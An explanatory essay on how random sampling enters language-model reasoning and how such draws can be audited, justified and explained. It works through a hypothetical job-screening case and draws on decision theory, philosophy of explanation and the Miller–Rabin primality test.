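# Auditing Random Choices Inside a Reasoning System

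## Random steps in a reasoning process

Some computer programs reason partly by chance. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its reasoning and its answer one small piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece by a weighted random draw. Copycat, an older program that solves analogy puzzles with strings of letters, uses chance to pick which comparison to pursue. This is usually harmless, but people also use language models to sort job applications, handle refunds and write code, where a draw in the middle of the reasoning can change what happens to somebody. Anyone who wants to justify, explain or check such a decision has to consider that the same program, given the same input, might have decided differently. An auditor can examine either the probabilities from which the program drew or the particular draw it made, depending on the complaint.

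In a hypothetical case, a company screens job applicants with a language model. The model reads an application, picks one of three past employees to compare the applicant with, and recommends an interview or a rejection based on that comparison. For one applicant, the model gives employee A a probability of 0.6, employee B 0.3 and employee C 0.1. It would recommend an interview if it picked A and a rejection if it picked B or C. The model samples B, and the company rejects the applicant.

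Real screening is messier than the invented case, but a model can give the same résumé different answers by chance. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, and ran each prompt 100 times. Across eight prompts they selected because the answer varied between runs, the model recommended an interview 46.3% of the time on average. They also chose this model because its answers varied so much, so the figure doesn't show how often screening depends on chance in general. In a real model, the chance is also spread over hundreds of small draws, whereas the invented case has a single draw with three labelled outcomes.

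### From scores to a word

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

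Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one.

Suppose the screening model has just written "Compare this applicant with" and each employee's name is one token. The three names have scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and all other tokens score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the temperature squares the exponentials, to 36, 9 and 1, while doubling it takes their square roots.

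| Temperature | A (interview) | B (rejection) | C (rejection) | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near zero | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| half | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| as set | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| double | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the applicant always gets the interview when the temperature is near zero, and rejection is the more likely result when the temperature is doubled. An engineer who adjusts the temperature, perhaps to make the model's prose livelier, also changes the applicant's chances without changing the model's assessment of the application. A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software that accepts this value usually takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

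*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, counts temperature sampling among the most common strategies. Two others, top-k and top-p sampling, trim the list of candidate tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, employee C would drop out and the probabilities for A and B would become roughly 0.67 and 0.33. Users cannot always change these settings. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores all three, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum.

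Then comes the draw itself. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, picture it as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. Employee A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.6, B the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9, and C the rest. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1, say 0.72, and finds whose stretch it falls in. Nothing about the applicant enters at this last step. (Much of the software that runs language models gets the same probabilities by another route, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe: it adds random noise to every score and takes the highest total.)

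### Where the number comes from

Computers normally produce numbers like the 0.72 with a pseudo-random number generator rather than by physical chance. The generator is a deterministic algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that behaves like random numbers for practical purposes. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the company reruns its system with the same model, input, settings and seed, and the arithmetic comes out the same, the system draws 0.72 at the same point and again makes the comparison with B.

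Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a sample from a distribution while the seed is open, and as a deterministic function of its inputs once the seed and everything else are fixed. Both descriptions are correct, and the outcome still involved chance. The company's rule gave the applicant a 0.3 probability of being compared with B, and looking up the seed afterwards doesn't change that.

Seeds also make abuse possible. An employee who wants to reject this applicant can try seeds in private until one produces a rejection. At a 0.4 chance per attempt, this takes 2.5 tries on average, and the run on file will look normal.

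### What a single draw can change

After each draw, the model appends the chosen token to its text and computes the next scores from the longer text. Choosing a different token early on therefore changes the scores at every later step, though the size of the change varies greatly.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked who the British head of state is and may begin by stating the current year. It then names Queen Elizabeth if it sampled "2021" and King Charles if it sampled "2024". To look for such turning points, they went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token, substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each substitution. One question depended on identifying an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained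 the most probable until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara instead and the continuations shifted to the wrong answer. In a word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by" at one point.

With 30 questions per task, Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt shift in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 32% of answers to questions like the one about the actress, and in none for a coin-flipping puzzle. They tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so these percentages should not be applied to current models, although current models use the same loop of drawing, appending and rescoring.

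A random draw can also greatly change the length of a model's reasoning while barely changing its accuracy. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They took chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that word with "To", kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. In the smallest model, the average length of the remaining reasoning on grade-school maths problems fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The opposite swap, replacing an opening typical of shorter reasoning with "Okay", lengthened the remainder from 48 tokens to 510 and changed accuracy by about one point.

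Some decisions may be mostly settled before any draw takes place. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity and could predict whether the model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. Pushing that activity in the relevant direction flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. For decisions like these, the draws in the written reasoning probably matter less than they appear to. The screening case, by contrast, is constructed so that the whole outcome depends on one draw. An auditor of a real system would have to find out which kind of decision they were examining.

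### Three things people call random

So far, "random" has meant that a program is designed to sample from probabilities it computes. People also use the word for two other things.

Numerical variation can make the same model give different outputs for the same input, even under greedy decoding, because of small rounding differences that depend on how the server processes the request. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one large model produced 80 different outputs. Such differences matter mostly where two options are nearly tied. In the screening case, A is twice as likely as B, and the drawn number, 0.72, is well inside B's range, so a rounding error at that step would almost certainly not change the result. Nobody intends this variation or can state its odds, whereas the company can say that B had a probability of 0.3.

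The other is a choice that the model only describes as random. Suppose the company had told its model to choose among the three employees with equal probability, and the model had written that it was picking B at random. The model would still be sampling tokens, but the three names would not necessarily have equal probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told several of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker would get past a truly even patrol 75% of the time. An attacker who targeted the server that the model inspected least often would have got through between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

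Gu and colleagues also examined the probabilities directly. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% of its probability on 3, while the version without the later stages of training gave each digit between about 6% and 14%. Changing the temperature did not remove the bias in the models they tested. A model's statement that it chose at random may therefore be false, and an auditor can test it by counting how often the model picks each option.

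### Justification, explanation and rationalisation

Philosophers of action distinguish the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but it did not motivate the ministers if they introduced the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. In Shakespeare's play, Othello's belief that his wife has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing.

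A justification gives reasons why a decision, or the rule that produced it, is acceptable, while an explanation describes what caused the decision. "The number was 0.72, which selected B, and comparison with B leads to rejection" is a good explanation of what happened to the applicant, but it does not justify the rejection. Any justification would have to include an argument that the rule is acceptable, that is, that choosing a comparison at random with these odds is an acceptable way to screen people.

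Definitions of rationalisation differ. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. Cushman recounts an experiment in which psychologists tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. People who believed they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *a theory of rationalization*, focuses on causes: the person accepts certain grounds for a belief, while the real causes of the belief are very different. Both definitions concern people, who may come to believe their own stories. For a machine, the causal part is enough. A rationalisation is a set of reasons that a person or machine gives after a choice and presents as its causes, although they did not cause it.

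The reasons can be true, and even good. Suppose the rejection letter says, "Employee B had a similar record and struggled in the job." That sentence is part of a true explanation, because the comparison did lead to the rejection once the draw had landed on B. But if the letter adds, "We compared you with B because B was the closest match," the added sentence is a rationalisation. The model gave A twice the probability of B, and B was selected because the random number drawn was 0.72.

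### Two audits and one applicant

A distribution audit checks the probabilities, usually by running the system many times. There is hardly another way to do this for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of only 20 tokens, too many to list with their probabilities. A draw audit checks that one particular draw followed the stated rule and used properly chosen randomness. Karvonen and colleagues make much the same distinction for companies that run models on behalf of others. Many different texts are statistically consistent with a given model, so a provider can cheat and still pass a test of the distribution. If the seed is fixed, a checker can recompute nearly every token; in their experiments, more than 98% matched exactly.

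The rejected applicant would learn the odds of getting an interview from a distribution audit. A thousand runs on the same application, each with a fresh seed, would give about 600 interviews, give or take about 30. The auditor could then change a detail in the file, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the odds changed. But the thousand runs would look the same even if a member of staff had simply typed in B on the day.

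A draw audit would settle that suspicion. It could establish that the seed was not picked to suit anybody, that it produced 0.72, and that 0.72 selects B. It would not show the applicant whether B deserved a weight of 0.3, or whether comparing people with former employees is a sensible way to hire, so an honest draw from prejudiced odds would still pass.

If the system passed both checks, the applicant would know that the odds had been three to two in favour of an interview and that the draw had not been rigged. No further fact about the applicant would explain the outcome, and someone with an identical file could have got the interview on the next run.

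## When it is reasonable to let chance decide, and what that justifies

Even if the draw was honest, the company must still explain why it let chance choose the comparison instead of telling the model to use the best one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, offers little support for choosing at random. It allows some exceptions, a few of them solid, but most fit penalty kicks and poker better than hiring.

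### Why an average cannot beat the best option

Suppose somebody has two options, one worth 10 and the other worth 8, and flips a weighted coin that selects the better one 60% of the time. The expected value of the flip is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, which is 0.8 less than taking the better option. No weighting does better than taking the better option, because the expected value is always a weighted average of 10 and 8, which can't exceed 10.

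The same holds when the values are uncertain. In Bayesian decision theory, a person gives each possible state of the world a probability and rates each option by its expected value, its average value over those states weighted by their probabilities. A draw among options is worth the average of their expected values. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states this argument in general form and asks which of its assumptions fail when randomizing seems sensible. The argument assumes that the person has usable probabilities, can carry out whichever option comes out best, and faces a world that does not react to the use of a coin.

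The screening model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do not measure the value of choosing employee A, B or C. But suppose, as the company would hope, they are the right degrees of confidence that each employee is the most informative comparison. Sampling from them would still do worse than always using A. It would find the best comparison 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while always using A would find it 60% of the time.

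### Ties

If both options are worth 10, a draw between them is also worth 10, so the argument gives no reason against drawing. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, describes such cases. People choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, according to the paper's definition as quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*. When their preferences are symmetrical, they pick. Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a guest who may take one candy from a bowl of candies that all look the same. Picking can also involve high stakes, as when someone grabs one of two apparently identical parachutes.

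A tie between options permits a random draw but does not require one, since the guest can just as well take the nearest candy. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) counts randomizing as one of four ways to proceed when reasons do not settle a choice, alongside picking, deferring and judging. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) points out that a coin adds to the tied options, because every possible weighting of the coin is one more equally good option. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) takes another objection from the philosopher Eugene Chislenko, which is that anyone who flips a coin must first decide which coin to use and which side stands for what. If they can settle that without a coin, they could have settled the original question the same way.

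Options that a person cannot rank are not necessarily tied, and choosing between them at random can do harm. According to *Randomization vs. Selection*, a paper in *Management Science*, systematically randomizing between such options may lead to a chain of decisions that loses money. For instance, a traveller may be unable to rank a holiday in Oslo against one in Rome, whether or not the Rome holiday includes breakfast. Two coin flips could move the traveller from Rome with breakfast to Oslo, then to Rome without breakfast, and the traveller would then pay to get the breakfast back.

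Comparisons A and B might predict job performance equally well, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of two. The company could then argue that they were tied, but when two equally good methods give opposite verdicts on the same person, that is a sign that the verdict is uncertain. The sensible response would be to use both comparisons or have somebody read the application.

### Sparing people regret

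Shao thinks flipping a coin can be better than other ways of breaking a tie because people regret the result less. They feel less responsible for the outcome. They also can't tell themselves they would have done better without the coin, because they might have made the same mistake. In Shao's example, a diner remembers two restaurants, one worth 10 and the other worth 5, but has forgotten which is which. Choosing either restaurant has an expected value of 7.5, and so does flipping a coin. The coin flip is therefore the better option if the diner would regret a bad dinner less after using it.

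Shao extends this to near-ties. If the diner is 51% confident that the first restaurant is the good one, the expected values are 7.55 for the first, 7.45 for the second and 7.5 for a coin flip. The coin flip is then the best choice if it lowers expected regret by more than 0.05 compared with choosing the first restaurant, and if it still beats the second once regret is counted for both.

This is compatible with the Bayesian argument, because the diner who flips a coin gets a dinner with less regret. The flip is therefore a third option, and the diner takes the best of the three. Zollman makes a similar point about people who enjoy flipping coins. Once the enjoyment counts as part of the outcome, the coin no longer merely mixes the original options. Shao assumes the sizes of the regrets and accepts that someone resilient to regret can reasonably keep choosing the option with the highest expected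 value.

The restaurant case also works because the diner bears the consequences of the choice. A hiring manager may feel less responsible because the software drew B, but that doesn't help the applicant. When someone else bears the consequences, feeling less responsible is more likely to be a danger than a benefit.

### Opponents who can predict

In a penalty kick, the kicker wants to shoot to one side while the goalkeeper dives to the other. A goalkeeper can exploit a kicker's habit, but a kicker who flips a fair coin shoots to the open side half the time, whatever the goalkeeper does. If both players randomize evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

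Even for a penalty kicker, the case for flipping a coin is limited. If the goalkeeper dives left and right equally often, always shooting left works as well as flipping a coin. If the goalkeeper dives left slightly more often, the kicker should always shoot right. The coin mainly protects people who suspect their opponent can outguess them, which is a good enough reason for many kickers to use one.

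Zollman argues that a player benefits from the opponent's uncertainty and that the player's own uncertainty is only a by-product. A simplified poker game from 1949 by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell illustrates this. Each player puts in $1. One holds a face-up card worth, say, 0.5, and the other, the bettor, holds a hidden card with a random value between 0 and 1. The bettor may then bet $2. With a higher card, the bettor should always bet. With a lower card, the bettor should bluff half the time. One bet in three is then a bluff, so the opponent, who risks $2 to win $4, does equally well by calling or folding.

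However, the bettor doesn't need a coin. The bettor can bluff with every card below 0.25 and never with a card between 0.25 and 0.5. The opponent can't see the card, so this fixed rule looks the same as a random one. The economist John Harsanyi later proved more generally that, in most games, small private differences in what the players want can replace the coin.

The company could argue that if applicants knew the model always compared them with A, they could write their applications to resemble A's, and that an unpredictable comparison would make this harder. A secret fixed rule or a seed that applicants don't know would serve the same purpose. But the company would need evidence that applicants do tailor their applications in this way, and it would have to explain why this form of protection is worth the weaker comparisons that come with it.

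### Trying things out

A diner who always orders the same good dish never finds out whether the kitchen makes a better one. To avoid this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, programs commonly choose each option with a probability proportional to how good they expect it to be. The program then uses the good options often and eventually tries the unknown ones. Exploration gives up some reward now to improve later choices, so it makes little sense on a last visit to the restaurant.

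Bayesians reply that a diner who assigns probabilities to how good each dish might be could work out the best sequence of orders in advance, without flipping a coin. They are right in principle, but Icard notes that such problems are too hard to solve exactly in practice, while a random rule takes little computation. There is a similar dispute about medical trials. Random assignment tends to balance unknown differences between groups of patients, but it can fail to balance known ones. If two of four patients share a trait that affects recovery, a random split into two pairs has a one in three chance of putting them in the same group. A researcher who assigns the patients by hand can avoid this.

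The company can't easily defend the draw as exploration, because it learns nothing about how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A company that wanted to learn would sometimes interview people its usual rule rejects and record how they turned out. Here, the applicant would have been interviewed under the usual comparison, with A, but was rejected because of the draw.

### Too little memory

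Time often runs out before anyone has found the best option. If the best option known at that point involves tossing a coin, Icard says, it is reasonable to toss it. This is compatible with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that for any randomized method there is a better nonrandomized one that takes more thought. Complexity theory does little to refute Jaynes, because most researchers in the field have come to believe that random steps do not let fast algorithms solve any fundamentally new problems.

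Limited memory is a stronger reason, and it applies even to someone who can think for as long as they like. In Icard's example, which builds on work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, an observer watches a long series of flips and has to say whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both are equally likely at the start, and the observer can remember only the current guess. One fixed rule is to start with "99%" and switch permanently to "90%" at the first tails. But a 99% coin also lands tails eventually. After 100 flips this observer is right about 68% of the time, after 200 flips about 57%, and after 500 barely more than half.

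If the observer goes back to "99%" with a probability of about 0.03 whenever the coin lands heads, this undoes many of the mistaken switches, and the observer is right about 77% of the time however long the series continues. A fixed rule must either go back after every heads, which would make it right about 55% of the time, or never go back.

The Bayesian argument fails here because the random step inside the rule produces behaviour that no fixed rule with the same memory can produce, so the rule's score isn't an average of the fixed rules' scores. Flipping a coin once at the start to select one of the fixed rules would still gain nothing, because the result would be an average of their scores.

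Icard describes a forgetful driver who faces the same problem. The driver meets 35 stop signs at empty junctions, each with a one-in-ten chance of a hidden patrol. A ticket costs 20, and the total wear on the car grows by 10% with every stop. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, at an average cost of about 27.1, but this requires keeping count. A driver who can't remember earlier signs pays 28.1 by always stopping and about 71 by never stopping. Skipping each sign with a probability of one in ten costs about 27.4 on average, nearly as good as the best plan. Zollman is sceptical of most arguments for randomizing, but he thinks a similar example, in which a driver forgets which turnings she has passed, may provide the strongest argument he considers for randomizing in one-person decisions.

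The screening company doesn't have this excuse, because its computers can store three employee records and the model could compare the applicant with all three using roughly three times as much computation.

### Wanting the coin but not the result

Zollman has a more general worry about anyone who strictly prefers a draw to the options in it. Under some theories of choice, people should sometimes have this preference. In one of them, people who can't settle on a single probability judge each option by the worst expected value it could have. For example, a traveller might know only that her first flight has between a 20% and a 70% chance of being late. A trip with a short layover is worth 1 if the flight is on time and 0 if it is late. One with a long layover is worth 0.2 if the flight is on time, because she will wish she had taken the short one, and 0.6 if it is late.

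The worst expected value is 0.3 for the short layover and 0.28 for the long one. It is 0.39 for a fair coin flip between them, because a high chance of delay hurts one trip and a low chance hurts the other. The traveller therefore flips the coin. Once she sees the result, she has a ticket she rates at only 0.3 or 0.28, so she wants to flip again. Zollman finds the same pattern in several theories that favour randomizing, where the person would rather not know the result of the draw and regrets the draw after finding out.

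Someone running a reasoning program can easily repeat a random draw, and the reason for making the first draw seems to justify a second equally well. A manager who dislikes the result can then present another run as following the same sensible policy. A rule that relies on chance therefore needs a clause making the first result final, because otherwise the person who decides when to stop drawing also has a large say in the decision.

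### Justifying the rule and justifying the result

A New York City judge once flipped a coin to decide whether to jail someone for 20 or 30 days. The critics, as Shao recounts, did not focus on the sentence itself. They complained that deciding this way offended society's commitment to rationality. Their complaint can be put as an argument:

1. A decision is justified only if reasons favoured it over its rivals.
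2. A random draw gives no reason in favour of the option it selects.
3. So a decision that depended on a random draw is not justified.

The second premise is hard to fault, since the number 0.72 had nothing to do with the applicant. A draw can give people a reason to act, as when two friends agree to abide by a coin toss. But that reason comes from their agreement, and the applicant made no such agreement.

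The first premise is too strong. It implies that every guest who takes a candy from the bowl chooses unjustifiably, since no reason favours that candy over the others. A weaker, more plausible premise is that a decision is unjustified if the reasons favoured an available alternative. This doesn't rule out choosing between tied options, but it still makes the company's choice unjustified if A was the better comparison. The judge's decision is probably unjustified too, because if 20 days was enough, the other ten served no purpose.

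Defenders of randomizing can reply that only the rule needs reasons, not each result it produces. This is often right. If a coach asks a penalty taker why she shot left, "I mix my shots evenly so that goalkeepers can't read me" is a complete answer, even if the goalkeeper saved this one.

The reply requires whoever sets the rule to justify it, and that person's reasons may not apply to everyone who has to follow it. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If everybody has to follow the same simple norm, the only one that works is for each person to go with a certain probability. The people who set the norm have a good reason for it, but someone whose coin toss comes up "stay home" has no particular reason to obey that evening, because going is just as good if everyone else follows the norm. Zollman calls this defence "somewhat limited".

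The screening company would struggle to identify a rule that anyone chose. Nobody there decided on odds of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which came from the model's training, the text of the application and a temperature setting. The company may have a decent argument for sampling in general, perhaps that it makes the model's writing less repetitive, but that argument doesn't justify a 0.3 chance of comparing this applicant with B. To rely on the rule, the company has to justify the specific odds that affected the applicant.

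Good average results don't justify every option in a random draw. Suppose the model considers C only because C and the applicant were born in the same country, but the system as a whole still picks better employees than the company's old method did. If the draw lands on C, the company has judged someone by their birthplace. The improvement came from A and B, so the company could have removed C and kept the benefit. Giving C a small probability makes this wrong less frequent, but doesn't make it acceptable.

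Top-p sampling can also drop C, but only because C is unlikely. If the model had given C a probability of 0.6, top-p would have kept it. The probabilities can't show which options are acceptable, so someone has to check that before the draw.

The limit is harder to accept when the bad option is useful. A tax office that inspects one return in a hundred at random burdens some honest people, but the threat of inspection keeps others honest. Most people would accept this, since the office may reasonably ask anyone to undergo an inspection. If the office instead fined one person in a hundred at random, whether or not they had paid their taxes, no amount of extra revenue would justify the fine to an honest taxpayer who received it. A random rule can fairly distribute a burden only if it is already fair to ask people to bear it.

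### Explaining what chance produced

The applicant may also want an explanation, which is a different request. Philosophers disagree about whether chance events have explanations and, if so, what they consist of.

Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern debate, held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. For events governed by statistical laws, this means showing that they were highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a patient who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. The penicillin explains the recovery if it makes recovery very likely. If the chance of recovery was below a half, Hempel's model can't explain why the patient recovered.

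On this view, neither the comparison with B, with a chance of 0.3, nor the rejection, with a chance of 0.4, has an explanation. Doubling the temperature would raise the chance of rejection to 0.53 and so bring the rejection slightly closer to having an explanation, which is strange because the application and the model's scores would be the same.

In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, Railton (1978) raises a similar objection using a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. He asks why, if the wheel is truly random, red should have an explanation and black none. Each particular stop is also improbable, so Hempel would have to say that we can explain why the wheel landed on red but not why it landed on any particular red stop. Richard Jeffrey had already proposed that what people understand in such cases is the process, and that the explanation is the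 same whatever the outcome. For the applicant, the explanation would be that the model drew from these three options with these odds, and B came up. Jeffrey made an exception for practically certain outcomes, which he thought Hempel's account could handle. Railton thinks this exception is unnecessary, because if understanding the process is enough for improbable outcomes, it is enough for probable ones too.

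In *Statistical Explanation*, Wesley Salmon (1971) bases explanation on statistical relevance, meaning whether a factor changes the probability of an outcome at all, whereas Hempel relies on high probability. Penicillin is relevant to recovery for patients with an ordinary strain of the infection but irrelevant for those with a resistant one. A full explanation lists the relevant factors, gives the probability of recovery for each combination of them, and identifies which combination applies to the patient.

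Salmon's explanation would give the applicant more to work with than Jeffrey's answer. Suppose a two-year gap in employment had raised B's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Salmon's explanation would include the gap, and the applicant could dispute whether it should count. It would not include the number 0.72. If the draw had gone the other way, the same factors would have explained an interview, and Salmon accepted this consequence. A separate weakness of the model is that a factor can be statistically related to an outcome without causing it, so including the gap would not prove that it had made the difference.

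Railton's own account keeps more of Hempel's structure. A uranium-238 nucleus lasts about 6.5 billion years on average, so its decay at any given moment is extremely improbable, but physicists can still explain it when it happens. They start from a theory of how particles escape from a nucleus and derive the probability of decay. They establish that this nucleus was of the right kind and deduce that it had that probability of decaying. Because the deduction establishes only the probability, they add in a parenthetical remark that the nucleus did decay. Railton thinks there is nothing more to know, and that demanding a reason why one possibility came about rather than another is demanding "chances without chance".

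Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, rejects the broader idea that every legitimate explanation must be a deduction, because physics suggests that the world is not deterministic. Railton's bracketed remark partly answers this objection, since he does not claim to deduce the event. But it also invites a doubt that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about all these models, that perhaps a theory of chance explains only the probabilities and nothing explains the individual outcomes.

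The reason for that doubt is simple. Two runs of the screening system that use physical randomness could be identical until the draw, after which one compares the applicant with A and the other with B. Since everything before the draw was the same in both runs, nothing before it can explain the difference. If explaining the rejection means saying why the applicant was rejected rather than interviewed, there is no explanation. Railton could accept all of this and still say that he has explained how the rejection came about. Both sides would give the applicant the same facts. They disagree about whether those facts explain the rejection or only the 40% risk of it, a disagreement that would probably matter little to the applicant.

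But most language models draw with a pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic, and Railton's model applies only to processes that are truly indeterministic. He argues that a process that only looks random has a deterministic explanation, so a statistical one is both unnecessary and impossible. The company's odds are therefore not physical chances like those of uranium decay.

With a seeded draw, then, the seed explains why the result was B rather than A. If the company took the seed from a physical source of noise, the seed itself was chosen by chance, and Railton's account applies to it. If a member of staff tried several seeds and kept one that led to a rejection, the explanation has to include what that person wanted. It would then be false to say that the rejection happened by chance, even though the model's odds were exactly as the company had stated.

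## Whether others can rely on a draw they did not make

If the company tells the rejected applicant that it took a random seed and kept the first result, the applicant has to take its word for it. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about a simpler case, in which an author draws numbers at random, does correct calculations with them, and asks readers to accept the conclusion.

### A test for prime numbers

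Searching for the factors of a very large number can take too long to be practical. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, quickly checks whether a number is prime, with a small chance of error that depends on random draws.

To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. Draw a number a between 2 and n − 2, raise it to the power d, and take the remainder after dividing by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise, square the remainder and take the new remainder after dividing by n, repeating this up to s − 1 times. If any of these remainders is n − 1, n passes. If none is, n is certainly composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself.

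A prime n passes every round because raising a to the power n − 1 always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and the only remainders whose squares give 1 are 1 and n − 1. Since the repeated squaring ends at 1, it must either start at 1 or go through n − 1.

Composite numbers sometimes pass too. One example is 91, which is 7 × 13. Since n − 1 is 2 × 45, 91 passes if the 45th power of a leaves a remainder of 1 or 90. The remainder is 57 when a = 2, which proves that 91 is composite, but it is 90 when a = 10, so 91 passes. In all, 91 passes for 16 of the 88 values of a from 2 to 89.

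Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible draws let an odd composite number pass. A composite therefore survives k independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/4ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is about 9 in 10 trillion. The probability that a survivor is composite also depends on how likely the number was to be prime before testing. Roughly one in 345 odd numbers of 300 digits is prime. If a randomly chosen odd number of that length survives 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 3 in 10 billion. Ten more rounds would make that bound about a million times smaller.

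### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians generally refuse to count such a result as a proof. In a series of papers that began in 1997, the philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no epistemic reason for this, meaning none based on how well the argument supports its conclusion. According to *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009), Fallis considered the properties that might separate acceptable proofs from randomized arguments and found that none did.

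Long proofs don't provide certainty. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills around 10,000 pages written by dozens of mathematicians. No one has followed all of it, and it almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Experts think they could repair these, but it would be bold to put the risk that they are wrong below one in a billion. By comparison, a composite number has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 15 rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test.

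A defender of the usual practice could say that a deductive proof is certain if nobody has made a mistake, whereas a random draw can be unlucky without any mistake. Fallis replied that mathematicians also accept proofs with missing steps. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem needed a formal system to be able to reproduce one of his earlier proofs. He published the theorem without showing that this was possible, and a full proof came out only decades later. Mathematicians also rely on paper and computers to preserve the intermediate results of long calculations, so they cannot say that they accept only what pure thought can establish.

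Fallis was discussing proof only as a way to establish that something is true. A good proof may also show why it is true, which a series of Miller–Rabin rounds doesn't do. But mathematicians publish proofs that explain very little when they are the first proofs of an interesting result.

### Easwaran's reply

Easwaran accepts all of this for the sake of argument and proposes a property that Fallis had not considered, transferability. A proof is transferable if considering its steps is enough to convince a relevant expert, who doesn't need to know where the steps came from. Experts who already accept the premises of an ordinary proof and can see that each step follows will be convinced even if its author is a notorious liar. A proof with gaps is also transferable if experts can see for themselves that the missing steps would work.

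Suppose an author publishes a Miller–Rabin run, with all the numbers drawn and all the calculations. Readers can check the calculations, but not that the author drew the numbers at random. A dishonest author could collect the 16 numbers that let 91 pass, starting with 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17, and present them as 16 random draws. Every calculation would be correct, and the stated chance of a composite passing all 16 rounds would be about 2 in 10 billion. Readers couldn't detect this from the list, because 16 honest draws are exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

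One possible fix is for everyone to use the same list, taken for instance from the digits of π. This prevents the author from choosing numbers to suit n, but the author may still be able to find a composite n that passes with the numbers on the list. Suppose the standard list were 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the author needed a prime from some large set. The author could offer 3,215,031,751, which passes with all four numbers, although it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351. Easwaran concludes that whoever makes the draws has to keep them independent of the number being tested.

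A published seed would leave the screening company with the same problem. An employee who couldn't change the seed could still keep adding spaces to the application and rerunning the model until it recommended a rejection.

Another repair is to let readers rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran objects that they would then be doing different calculations from the author's, so they wouldn't be checking the same proof. A reader who reruns an ordinary computer proof goes through the same steps as the author. The Miller–Rabin result is reproducible like a laboratory experiment, which he considers valuable but different from being transferable.

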